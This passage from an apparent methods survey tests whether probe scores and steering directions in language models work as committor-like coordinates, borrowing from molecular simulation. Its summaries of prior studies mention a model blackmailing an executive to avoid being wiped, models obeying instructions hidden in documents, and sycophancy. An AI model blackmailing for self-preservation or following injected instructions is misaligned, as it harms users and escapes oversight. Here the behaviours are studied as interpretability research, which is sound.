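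"Thought Anchors: Which LLM Reasoning Steps Matter?" (2025) measured a sentence's importance by comparing the final answers a model reaches after writing that sentence with those it reaches after writing one with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation.

An older method, which interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer at once, gave a different ranking, in which calculations mattered most. A forced answer can differ greatly from the committor. For example, just before a decisive calculation that the model almost never gets wrong, a forced answer may be a guess, even though nearly every continuation would end correctly.

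In *Thought Branches* (2025; ICLR 2026), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues applied sentence resampling to decisions. In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. A model often repeats a removed idea later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole response. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence.

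Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by hand or copied from other responses had almost no effect on the blackmail rate, while sentences with similar meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects. Edited prefixes may therefore be a poor substitute for prefixes the model reaches by itself, just as hand-picked states can distort a chemist's histogram.

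The change from one outcome to another can also be gradual. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the first part of each response into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the response they copied, the more often the continuations gave the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible for the change.

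Their study of job applications comes closer to a level set, because it groups prefixes from many responses. For each résumé and each of four candidate names, they generated 500 responses from Qwen3-8B, then generated one new continuation from every sentence in each response. They sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning and calculated each cluster's average effect on the rate of interview offers. Calling the candidate overqualified, for instance, strongly favoured a rejection. But the clusters group prefixes by the meaning of their last sentence, not by the value of a proposed coordinate, and one continuation per prefix cannot give σ.

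In the same study, the interview rate averaged 46% across eight prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. That resembles the σ of a committor histogram and is about Peters's minimal standard. However, the prompts were chosen because their answers varied. Selecting prompts by their outcome rates makes the spread small whatever the coordinate, so this figure cannot support any proposed coordinate.

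### Steering before and after an answer settles

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined Forking Paths Analysis with steering. They used Llama-3.2 3B Instruct on four maths and science questions, chosen so that the most common answer appeared in four to six of ten trial responses.

Their steering direction for an answer was the usual difference of averages between 500 responses that ended with it and 500 that did not. They computed this direction at different token positions and kept the one that best separated the two groups, with about 80% accuracy. In the main example it came from token 200, near the end, where the text probably already contained the answer. They then sampled ten continuations from each token position in the original response, adding the direction at every new token. Steering success was the share of these continuations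 that gave the target answer, minus the share that did so without steering.

In the main example, selling a book for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the question asks for the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but at token 114 the response starts to calculate "the loss" and ends with a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer was fairly successful before that token but almost never worked afterwards. Across positions, log steering success correlated with the log of the correct answer's unsteered probability (R = 0.57). The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64.

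Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer when it is least certain, but their correlation supports a narrower claim because it uses the probability of the target answer, not uncertainty. Uncertainty rises with that probability only while the probability is low. When the target answer already has a 95% chance, the model is nearly certain, and steering can add at most five percentage points.

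Any push that multiplies the odds of the target by a fixed factor would produce a similar pattern. Tripling the odds raises a probability from 0.01 to 0.03, from 0.1 to 0.25, or from 0.5 to 0.75, so the gain grows from 0.02 to 0.15 to 0.25. A direction that leaves out an important variable could produce these gains as easily as a true coordinate. The positions in one response are also far from independent, and much of the correlation in the main example may come from the single change at token 114.

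If researchers steer only after the outcome has settled, a low flip rate may reflect their choice of prefixes more than their choice of steering direction.

In a second experiment, Zur and colleagues used ten algebra questions to train linear probes to predict the whole outcome distribution from the activations at each token. They measured the error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Probes on Llama's activations had an error of 0.11. Probes on the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, as it processed the same text, had an error of 0.19, while always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Llama's activations may therefore contain some information about its later answers that is hard to get from the text, but Gemma's result suggests that most of the information about those answers is in the text. The test held out token positions rather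 than whole questions, which makes prediction easier because neighbouring positions usually have similar outcome distributions.

### Probes trained on outcome frequencies

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, trained probes on resampled outcomes for four reasoning models and six behaviours. The behaviours included refusing a request, obeying an instruction hidden in a document, and siding with a user who is in the wrong. For each prompt they sampled ten responses, cut each response after every sentence, and sampled ten continuations from each cut. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some of the first ten responses but not in others.

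Ten continuations per prefix are enough to train a probe but too few to estimate a single prefix's committor reliably. In one example, a response beginning "Okay, so I need to" had an estimated 70% chance of complying with a request, compared with 40% for one beginning "Alright, so I need to". Kortukov and colleagues present this as a large effect of a small change in wording. But if both openings had the same committor of 0.55, sampling ten continuations from each would still produce a gap of at least 30 percentage points about a quarter of the time.

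Their linear probes used activations from a middle layer at the end of each sentence. On new prompts, the probes correctly predicted the more likely outcome for 64 to 91% of prefixes. The average error in the predicted probability was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the three multiple-choice behaviours and typically 0.1 to 0.2 for the other three.

Part of this error comes from the labels. For a prefix with a committor of 1/2, the frequency in ten continuations is off by 0.12 on average, so even a probe that gave the exact committor would have an average error of 0.12. If the prefixes with a score of 0.5 had committors spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average error at that score would be 0.27. The published averages cover all scores together, so they cannot show whether the prefixes scored 0.5 have committors close to 1/2 or spread evenly from 0 to 1.

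Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes only on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour is already present. These probes were much worse at predicting the outcome from earlier points in the reasoning. The researchers distinguish *detection features*, which respond to behaviour already in the text, from *prediction features*, which indicate what is likely to follow. Steering directions usually come from finished text, as in the book example, so a steering direction and a predictive probe for the same behaviour can have quite different level sets.

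Predictive probes can also steer a model without changing any activations. The model writes several candidates for its next sentence, a small neural network scores them in place of a linear probe, and the procedure keeps the candidate with the highest or lowest score. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this changed how often the model preferred a smaller, earlier reward from 46% to either 5% or 89%. It had less effect elsewhere, for instance lowering wealth-seeking answers by gpt-oss-20b only from 7.7% to 6.3%. The probe only has to rank candidates for the same prefix correctly, so equal scores need not mean equal committors across prefixes.

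### A benchmark that leaves out undecided prefixes

In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes and other methods on nine chain-of-thought tasks. They warn that one sampled response is an unreliable label for a random process, and several of their tasks use 30 to 50 continuations per prefix.

Probes predicted whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens with an AUC above 0.90, even when they were trained on different kinds of questions from those in the test. Linear probes were also among the best methods for predicting whether Gemma 3 27B would use a command to delete itself after being told repeatedly that its answer was wrong.

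For the first of these tasks, however, Ivanova and colleagues kept a test prefix only if at least 45 of its 50 continuations had the same outcome. For the second, they discarded prefixes with intermediate self-deletion rates. The remaining prefixes are clear cases, like those in the example of the 99.8% accurate probe with a flat histogram.

Another task, which includes intermediate cases, is to predict how uncertain Qwen3-32B is about its answer partway through its reasoning, as measured by forced answers. Linear probes did worse than predicting the average uncertainty, even on questions like those in the training data. A more flexible probe that used activations from the whole text explained 42% of the variance on such questions, but on new data sets every method typically did worse than predicting the average. These results are a reason to doubt that a linear score that separates clear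 cases will also give correct values for undecided ones, although forced answers are not committors.

### How close these studies come to a histogram test

Most of these studies have enough continuations per prefix for a committor histogram, but they group the prefixes differently:

| Study | Continuations per prefix | How it groups prefixes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues, 2024 | 30 per likely next token | by response | sudden changes in the outcome distribution |
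| Bogdan and colleagues | 100 | by response | effect of each sentence on the answer |
| Macar and colleagues, résumés | 1 | by meaning of the last sentence | average change in the interview rate |
| Zur and colleagues, steering | 10 with steering | by response | correlation of steering success with outcome probability |
| Kortukov and colleagues | 10 | by model and behaviour | average error and accuracy of the probe |
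| Committor histogram test | at least 2 | by value of the candidate coordinate | mean and σ of the committors |

None of these studies takes prefixes with the same probe score, or the same value along a steering direction, and reports how much their outcome probabilities vary. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published committor histogram test of a probe or steering direction in a language model, though someone may have run an equivalent test under another name.

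*Commitment Before Realization* (2026) uses the word "committor" for masked diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over a series of steps. A procedure called guidance can push each step towards a target, such as a constraint on the finished text. The *base committor* of a partly filled text is the probability of meeting the target if the remaining steps run without guidance, and the *guided committor* is the probability if guidance stays on. The average difference between the two over many partly filled texts helps determine when guidance can stop. This use does not require a candidate coordinate, and the average difference does not measure how much committors vary among texts with the same score.

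Kortukov and colleagues have the most suitable data for the missing test. Each of their evaluation prefixes has a probe score and ten continuations, so an analyst could take the prefixes with scores between 0.45 and 0.55, calculate the variance of their outcome frequencies, and apply Peters's correction. Many of these prefixes come from the same prompt, so a bootstrap would have to draw whole prompts. The researchers released their resampling data, so a first test might need no new continuations.

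The average error that the resampling studies report is not a substitute for the committor histogram test. For sodium chloride, Mori and colleagues' committor estimates also followed the expected curve overall but varied widely near q = 0.

The same data would allow the opposite check, which is to select prefixes whose continuations split evenly and compare their probe scores. Geissler and colleagues made the equivalent check on ion pairs, and *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009) describes it in general form. Ten continuations per prefix are too few to select these prefixes reliably, since a prefix with a committor of 0.3 still splits five to five about one time in ten.

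Either check may give different results for different prompt formats. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) examines which of a fixed set of answers a model prefers before it states one. Linear readouts trained on one prompt format recover this preference accurately, but the direction that represents it shifts between formats. A readout trained on several formats together also works well, so the formats share some of the information. A histogram that pools prompt formats could therefore be broad even if separate probes, each trained on one format, would give narrow histograms.

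## Defining state and randomness for a language model

Estimating a committor requires a state to restart from and a source of randomness that varies between runs. A language model has several candidates for each, and the result depends on which ones the researcher picks. In the data from Kortukov and colleagues, for example, each probe score comes from a single activation vector, but the continuations start from a whole prefix.

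### The prefix, the cache and a single vector

With the network's weights and the sampling rule fixed, the probability that a prefix x continues with the tokens y₁, y₂, … is

p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The network computes each next-token probability from the preceding tokens alone, so the prefix determines the probability of every possible continuation. p_B(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that reach B before A. It is the same whether the model wrote the prefix or a researcher pasted it in.

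A committor depends on the sampling rule as well as the text. *Commitment Before Realization* defines a committor only for a stated procedure for generating the rest of the output, and includes in the state any further history the procedure uses. Adding a steering vector at every later token changes how the rest is generated, so the same prefix has different committors with and without steering.

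Software that runs a language model keeps a *cache* of vectors for every layer and every earlier position, so that it doesn't have to process the whole prefix again for each new token. Later tokens depend on the earlier text only through these vectors. The cache is computed deterministically from the prefix, so the two have the same committor unless someone edits the cache. An edited cache may not correspond to any text.

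A single activation vector is not a complete state. The last layer's output vector at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token, but the token after that also depends on the cache. A vector from a middle layer doesn't even determine the next token's probabilities, because the remaining layers also use information from earlier positions.

An experiment with a language model that moves through a small grid world is consistent with this. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took reasoning the model had written for one decision and inserted it into another. The model's choice of move followed the inserted text, whereas editing activations during the reasoning gave only limited control. The second result is weaker evidence, since other edits might have worked better.

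A probe score is still a valid coordinate, because the prefix determines the vector and the vector determines the score. The distance between two ions also leaves out the water around them, but a chemist testing it as a coordinate restarts each run with every water molecule in place. Similarly, a probe's level set consists of prefixes, so each run has to restart from a whole prefix.

That prefix should end at the token where the probe takes its vector. If the text continues past that token, the committor may change while the score stays the same, which widens the histogram regardless of the probe's quality. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to its position, so a researcher can collect vectors from finished responses and cut the text at those positions afterwards.

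The gap between the vector h and the full prefix also divides the spread of committors into two parts:

σ² = Var(E[p_B | h] | q) + E[Var(p_B | h) | q].

The first part comes from information in the same vector that the probe misses, and a better probe could remove it. The second comes from other layers and positions, so no probe on h can remove it. The second part is hard to measure directly because different prompts almost never produce identical vectors. But if a more flexible model trained on the same vectors can predict the resampled frequencies of new prefixes that have equal probe scores, then at least some of the missing information was in the vector.

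### Time in tokens and time in layers

Researchers treat two kinds of sequence in a language model as time. One runs from token to token, with a random draw at each step. The other runs from layer to layer while the network processes a fixed prefix, with no random draws.

*Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2025) tre ​ats layers as time. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token passages and followed the last token's vector through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Rotating and stretching the vector predicted its later positions fairly well. The remaining errors looked like Gaussian noise whose variance grew exponentially with depth, so they described the paths with the kind of random equation physicists use for diffusing particles.

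However, Sarfati and colleagues stress that the true paths are deterministic. Running the same passage again gives the same path. Their noise term represents the error of a linear prediction from one token's vector, which has 1,024 of the roughly 1.2 million activation values that the layers produce for each passage. Someone could draw fresh noise from their equation and calculate a committor across layers, but it would describe the approximation, not the network.

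The committor of a prefix is therefore the same at every layer, though a probe can read it more easily at some layers than at others. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes for whether a model invokes a tool worked best in late layers and near the last tokens. The improvement with depth is not evidence that the model was becoming more likely to call the tool from layer to layer, because the chance of a call was the same at every layer.

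The model does not sample the user's message, so a prefix that stops partway through the message has a committor only if the researcher also specifies how likely each possible ending is. For a tool call, the natural starting point is the end of the prompt.

### What differs from run to run

Token sampling is the main source of randomness. A random number generator supplies a new number for each token, and its starting value, the *seed*, determines all of these numbers. Two runs with the same prefix and seed normally give the same continuation, so they count as one run.

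Temperature changes the committor, and not always by making the likelier outcome more likely. Suppose a model responds without reasoning first, and its first token decides whether it calls a tool. The marker that opens a call has a probability of 40%, and ten different ways to begin a reply have 6% each. A reply is then the likelier outcome at a temperature of 1, but lower temperatures favour the call:

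| Sampling rule | Probability of a call |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 1, five likeliest tokens only | 0.63 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Temperature 0 | 1 |

The second row shows *truncation*, a common setting that discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Here it removes six of the ten ways to begin a reply. If the call marker were one of the discarded tokens, the committor would drop to exactly 0.

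When the first token decides the outcome, the committor can be computed without sampling. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* records the log-probability that a model starts a tool call. If a call can come only at the start of a response, this gives the committor without binomial noise. For a model that reasons first, it would give only the probability of calling a tool immediately.

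Tools and other parts of the environment can also add randomness. A search may return different pages on different days, for example, which can affect whether an agent eventually sends an email. The first tool call isn't affected, because no tool has responded yet. A researcher can replay one recorded result in every run or let the result vary, and the two choices give different committors. If the agent has changed any files, the text no longer describes the whole situation, and each run must also start from a copy of the files. The grid world of Okcu and colleagues avoids both problems, because every prompt shows the complete grid and whether the agent has the key, and each move has a fixed effect.

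Finally, the arithmetic can vary. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the order of additions can depend on the batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) relays Thinking Machines Lab's finding that this dependence is a main reason the same prompt can give different answers at zero temperature.

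Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on a small Qwen model in 16-bit arithmetic. Processing a text in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed the top-scoring token at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. The largest change in the gap between these scores was 0.086. At a temperature of 1, a change of that size shifts a 50% chance of choosing one of two tokens by about two percentage points, which is less than the standard error of five percentage points from 100 runs.

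Small numerical changes matter much more when the model always picks the top token, because one different token can change the rest of the response. In Du and Khan's *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), switching between two 16-bit number formats changed the output for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports larger variation in reasoning models, whose two leading tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. The variation almost disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

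### Why greedy decoding tells nothing about gradual commitment

*Greedy decoding* is sampling at zero temperature. Every committor is then 0 or 1, as long as the arithmetic is the same in every run. On every level set, σ therefore has the largest value that the mean μ allows, which is 0.5 if μ is 1/2. No coordinate's histogram can peak at 1/2, so peaks at 0 and 1 are not evidence that the model committed suddenly or that this coordinate is worse than another.

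Greedy runs also don't show when a single response became settled. Suppose a model reasons for 800 tokens and then calls a tool. Restarting it greedily from any point in the reasoning reproduces the remaining tokens and the same call, so the committor is 1 from the beginning, even if the reasoning wavers. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* proves this in general and calls it a tautology of deterministic decoding.

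That paper also follows greedy responses, but at each position it computes the model's log-odds of "yes" over "no" if the answer came next. These log-odds can take intermediate values even when the model's path is deterministic. On simple arithmetic questions, Qwen3-4B's preference became stable on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. However, the log-odds are a form of forced answer, which can differ greatly from a committor, as it did on Bogdan and colleagues' maths problems.

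Variation in the arithmetic between greedy runs is not a suitable source of randomness for estimating a committor. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that repeating a computation with the same batch size and text length gave identical results, and that batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same error statistics. So 100 greedy runs on a busy server may include only a few distinct computations. If 70 of them end in a tool call, the estimate of 0.7 may mostly reflect how busy the server was. The binomial correction does not apply to such runs, because they are not independent.

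A histogram test therefore needs a positive sampling temperature, preferably the one at which people use the model. If they use greedy decoding, a test at temperature 0.7 describes a different process from the one that produces the model's behaviour.

### What averaging over velocities can hide

Molecular simulations can have a similar problem. Under deterministic laws of motion, the positions and velocities of all the atoms together determine where a run ends. The *phase-space committor*, p_B(x, v), depends on the positions x and the velocities v. The histogram test normally uses the *configurational committor*, which averages over velocities drawn at the simulated temperature:

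p_B(x) = ∫ p_B(x, v) ρ(v) dv,

where ρ(v) is the probability density of the velocities. Little is lost if the dynamics are diffusive. But if the molecule crosses the barrier before it forgets its velocity, the average hides part of what determines the outcome.

In *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026) studied two molecules of this kind, retinal and p-coumaric acid. Both are the light-absorbing parts of certain proteins, and both can slowly twist around a double bond without light. In retinal, a crossing took 0.128 picoseconds on average, about a sixteenth of the roughly 2 picoseconds that the simulated friction needed to damp the molecule's velocity.

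Töpfer and colleagues trained a neural network on atomic positions alone and checked it on 438 retinal structures, with 200 pairs of runs from each. Its predictions were accurate for committors between 0.02 and 0.98, and the learned coordinate passed the test because the histogram near 1/2 had a narrow peak. However, they warn that near 1/2 the velocity may carry a lot of information about the outcome.

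As an extreme case, suppose a molecule at the top of the barrier always keeps moving in its initial direction. Its initial velocity then determines the outcome, so p_B(x, v) is 0 or 1. Half of the redrawn velocities point each way, so p_B(x) is 1/2 for every structure at the top, and σ is 0. The narrow peak is correct for the positions, but it does not mean that each run is undecided when it starts.

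Töpfer and colleagues did not calculate the phase-space committor, so how much the average hides in retinal is still an estimate. Their evidence that motion matters comes from the successful crossings, in which the heavy carbon chain turned first, a light hydrogen atom then swung round quickly near the top of the barrier, and the chain completed its turn. Along the lowest free-energy path, the two parts turn together. They attributed the difference to the unequal masses, predicted a stronger effect in p-coumaric acid, where the masses are more unequal, and found it in simulations.

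A language model's whole prefix contains everything from the past that can affect the future, apart from changes in the environment, because each random draw is independent of the earlier ones and the chosen token joins the prefix before the next draw. The model therefore has no hidden variable analogous to velocity in a physical system.

The same loss can occur if a researcher averages over part of the prefix. Suppose the software shuffles the list of available tools before every run, and the model calls the search tool only when it comes first or second of four. Pooling the runs for one question gives a search frequency of 1/2, although every prompt has a committor of 0 or 1. If this happens for every question, the histogram has a narrow peak at 1/2, which hides the missing variable, tool order. Treating each order as a separate state would reveal the dependence on order.

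A probe score also doesn't show whether it has been rising or falling. Two prefixes may both score 0.5, one after rising from 0.1 and the other after falling from 0.9. If their committors differ, the earlier scores contain useful information, and a coordinate that includes history, like Banushkina and Krivov's, could use it.

### When a tool-call run has ended

Töpfer and colleagues defined their outcome sets by the angle of twist around retinal's double bond. Angles within 20 degrees of one flat shape counted as A, angles within 20 degrees of the other counted as B, and each run stopped as soon as it entered either set. For the first tool call, an equally explicit rule is:

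- **B:** the model completes a tool call that the surrounding software accepts.
- **A:** the model ends its turn without such a call.
- **Undecided:** anything else, including a call that appears only as a draft in the reasoning.

The researcher also has to decide beforehand how to treat a call in the wrong format. Under this rule, the call counts for neither side, and the run continues if the software lets the model try again.

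Outcome A combines several behaviours. When2Call, one of the two test collections that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, distinguishes direct answers, requests for missing information and statements that the tools cannot help. A researcher who wants to distinguish answering from asking can estimate a probability for each outcome from the same continuations, and these probabilities add up to 1.

A run used to estimate a committor should continue even after its answer seems settled, because the estimate also depends on the minority of runs that later change course. Stopping early works better when the goal is only to get an answer with less computation. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that the probability of the final answer often settles in a single reasoning step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up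 to 55% with little effect on performance.

Such changes are common early in the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the grid-world model's reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. The chance of a change at the next interruption fell from 13% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 2% in the last tenth. Stopping at the first clear preference would therefore score some runs wrongly. Stopping at the point after which the preference never changes is not possible, because that point can be identified only once the run is over.

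Some outcomes can also reverse after they occur. *Commitment Before Realization* describes partly written texts that meet a constraint at one stage and violate it by the end. Such a run reaches B if B means meeting the constraint at any time, but not if B means meeting it in the finished text. The first tool call avoids this ambiguity because later tokens cannot undo it. In many systems, though, a model can write part of a direct answer and then call a tool in the same turn, so A begins only when the turn ends.

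Length limits leave some runs undecided. If 40 of 100 continuations call a tool, 40 reply and 20 reach the limit first, the chance of a call without the limit could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, before allowing for sampling noise. Dropping the 20 gives 0.5, which is right only if they would have split evenly. They might not, because unusually long reasoning may lead to a tool call more or less often than shorter reasoning does. The simplest remedy is to continue those runs with a higher limit. If people use the model with the original limit, running out of tokens is a third outcome, and the researcher should report it separately.

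### Errors in scoring the outcome

A program can recognise a tool call by its format, but it can make mistakes even when the format is simple. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, a strict program missed some models' final answers because the models had numbered their lines. A more tolerant program found them.

Outcomes such as refusals usually require a person or another language model as a judge. Suppose a judge labels a fraction a of A runs as B, and a fraction b of B runs as A, independently in each run. A state with committor p then appears to have a committor of

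p′ = a + (1 − a − b)p.

The apparent standard deviation is (1 − a − b)σ, so the errors make the committor distribution look narrower. With 10% errors in both directions, a complete split has peaks at 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1. A coordinate with a true σ of 0.18 appears to have a σ of 0.144, so it meets Peters's standard of 0.15 when it should fail. Sampling more continuations does not correct this, and Peters's correction removes only sampling noise. The researcher has to estimate a and b from a hand-labelled sample, then divide the apparent σ by 1 − a − b.

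That calculation fails if the judge's errors depend on the prompt. For example, if a user's message quotes a tool call, the judge might mistake every reply to that prompt for a tool call. The prompt's true committor could be 0 while its estimate is 1, and several prompts like this would create a false second peak. A hand-labelled sample should therefore include several continuations from each of many prompts, to show whether the errors cluster in particular prompts.

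## Obtaining network states that share one coordinate value

The width of a committor histogram depends on which states the researcher collects, even when they all have the same coordinate value. Suppose that most prompts with a probe score of 0.5 have a committor of 1/2, but some are nearly settled, half of them with a committor of 0.1 and half with 0.9. If nearly settled prompts make up a tenth of the sample, σ is 0.13 and the probe meets Peters's standard. If they make up half of the sample, σ for the same model and probe is 0.28, almost the value for a flat distribution.

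A test result therefore holds only for a stated *reference distribution*, which specifies how often each state occurs. The sample should contain the states of one level set in the same relative proportions as in that distribution.

### Choosing the reference distribution

For a molecule, the equilibrium distribution is the natural one to draw states from, and a simulation with a stiff spring on the coordinate is enough to sample it. Evans, Cameron and Tiwary (2022) show in *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps* that, as the spring's stiffness goes to infinity, averages over the restrained simulation approach the equilibrium averages over all states with that coordinate value.

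A language model assigns probabilities to its own continuations, but not to the messages that people send it. Someone has to choose the prompts, for example from user logs, a benchmark or a program that generates them, and the choice can matter a great deal. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B was asked to review something, it called a tool 4% of the time if the tool could write a file and 100% of the time if the tool could submit a review. If a probe score missed this difference, a set of prompts that all offered the same tool would not reveal the error.

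If prefixes end partway through the reasoning, the researcher also needs a rule for where to cut each response. Cutting when the score first reaches 0.5 favours prefixes whose score has just risen or fallen to that value. Cutting at a randomly chosen sentence and keeping the prefix if its score is 0.5 gives a different mixture of prefixes. Either rule is legitimate, but they can give different values of σ.

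### Selecting prefixes that occur naturally

The simplest method is to compute the probe score for many prefixes from the reference distribution and keep those whose scores fall in a narrow bin around the target. When the score is read at the end of the prompt, this takes one pass through the network per prompt and no text generation. When it is read partway through the reasoning, the model first has to generate the reasoning up to that point.

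The number of candidate prompts needed depends on how rare the wanted score is. If a calibrated probe has an AUC of 0.95 and its scores follow a normal distribution around the boundary, as in the probit example, about 4% of prompts score between 0.45 and 0.55. Finding 100 of them then takes about 2,300 candidates. A benchmark of mostly clear cases would require more.

The width of the bin adds to the width of the histogram. If a perfect coordinate has scores spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.55, its committors have a standard deviation of 0.03, which hardly matters. With a bin from 0.3 to 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.12, and a coordinate with a true σ of 0.10 would appear to have a σ of 0.15. These figures assume that the scores match the observed frequencies. If the probe is badly calibrated, a narrow range of scores may cover a wide range of committors. The analyst can check for this by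 plotting the frequency of calls against the score within the bin, and can subtract the variance that the slope explains.

This method adds no bias of its own if the researcher selects on the score alone and uses prompts that the probe did not see in training. Training pushes each prompt's score towards its recorded outcome, so training prompts that still score near 0.5 are the ones the probe could not fit, and they may be unusual.

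A sample can also look larger than it is. If 60 of 100 selected prompts come from one template with different names filled in, those 60 may provide little more evidence than a single prompt. A nearly empty bin is another warning sign, because widening it to reach the planned sample size brings back the problem of bin width.

### Biasing the sampling of text

When the wanted score is very rare, a researcher can make the model produce it more often and correct for the bias afterwards. Chemists do this with *umbrella sampling*, which adds an artificial energy U to keep a simulation near the wanted value. For text, the equivalent is to sample prefixes with probability proportional to

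p(x) exp(−U(q(x))), with U(q) = ½κ(q − s)²,

where p(x) is the model's own probability of writing x, s is the target score and κ sets how strongly the bias holds the score near s. Each sampled prefix then gets a weight proportional to exp(U(q(x))), which cancels the bias. Prefixes with exactly the same score all have the same weight, so the bias does not change their relative proportions. The weights only correct for differences in score across the bin.

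A language model generates text from left to right and cannot sample from this biased distribution directly. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues solved a similar problem by adapting transition path sampling in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). They asked how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, generates text that is very hard to read. Their measure, φ, was a standard readability index based on the lengths of words and sentences. Every completion had 100 tokens and continued the same opening about a rhinoceros in a forest.

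Each step of their procedure cuts the current completion at a random token and lets the model write a new ending. The new version replaces the old one with probability

min(1, exp(−λ(φ′ − φ))),

where φ′ is the new reading and φ the old one. A negative λ favours text that is harder to read. The model's own probabilities do not appear in this rule, because they cancel when the model itself writes the new ending. Dorman and colleagues ran chains of such steps at ten increasing strengths of bias in each direction, then combined the samples with an estimator called MBAR, which recovers the unbiased distribution from several biased ones.

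Dorman and colleagues compared the biased chains with ordinary sampling, using the same number of tokens for each (more than 400 million). Ordinary sampling left many bins in the tails of the distribution empty. The biased chains filled them and reached densities orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower relative confidence intervals. In the extreme tails, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by almost their full value, so Dorman and colleagues trust those only to the right order of magnitude.

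Strongly biased chains often got stuck in repetitive text, such as a story in which the syllable "ru" repeats more than 50 times. Almost any change to such a text made it less extreme, so the rule rejected the change. To detect stuck chains, Dorman and colleagues ran several chains at each bias strength and discarded the samples from any strength where the chains disagreed. They also checked that neighbouring biased distributions overlapped enough for MBAR to connect them.

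The same procedure can sample a level set by using the probe score at a fixed token, say the 200th token of the reasoning, and accepting a change with probability min(1, exp(U(q) − U(q′))). With κ = 25 and a target of 0, a move from a score of 0.1 to 0.4 is accepted about 15% of the time. Dorman and colleagues warn that the method cannot bias towards a quantity with only two values, because there are no intermediate values to move through. This rules out using the outcome itself, a call or no call, but not a probe score.

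Successive samples resemble each other, especially at the start of the text, where few cuts fall and the rule usually rejects the resulting changes. The bootstrap should therefore treat each chain, not each prefix, as one unit. Each chain keeps its prompt fixed, so combining prompts requires weighting each one by how often it would reach the target score without the bias. Giving them equal weight changes the reference distribution.

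*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that avoids long chains. It generates many weighted responses in parallel and pauses at checkpoints to sort them into bins by a candidate coordinate. It then copies responses in sparsely filled bins, removes some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each bin's total weight stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting probability estimate is unbiased for any choice of coordinate.

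A poor coordinate does make the estimate less precise. One term in their formula for the error is the variance, within each bin, of the probability that a prefix ends in the rare event. That probability is a committor, so this variance is σ² for the bin. The gain over ordinary sampling is therefore an indirect measure of how good the coordinate is. For one TinyStories prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 completions, the number of ordinary samples that each weighted sample was worth depended heavily on the coordinate:

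| Coordinate used to sort the prefixes | Gain over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 |
| Toxicity of the text so far | 0.38 |
| Last token's activations at layer 3, then toxicity | 1.01 |
| Average activations at layer 4, then toxicity | 2.16 |

Sorting by toxicity alone was worse than not sorting, perhaps because the opening of a story rarely contains anything toxic. Sorting in this way is close to a committor test, but the activation-based coordinates were clusters of whole vectors, not a probe score. The published measure of coordinate quality also combines the variance within bins with the randomness of later tokens, so it does not give σ for a level set.

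Steering can also produce rare prefixes without changing the reference distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a steered model to write harmful responses more often, then reweights them to estimate how often the unsteered model would write them. To sample a level set in this way, a researcher would generate prefixes with steering on, recompute their probe scores with steering off, and give each prefix in the bin the weight

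p(x)/p_steered(x).

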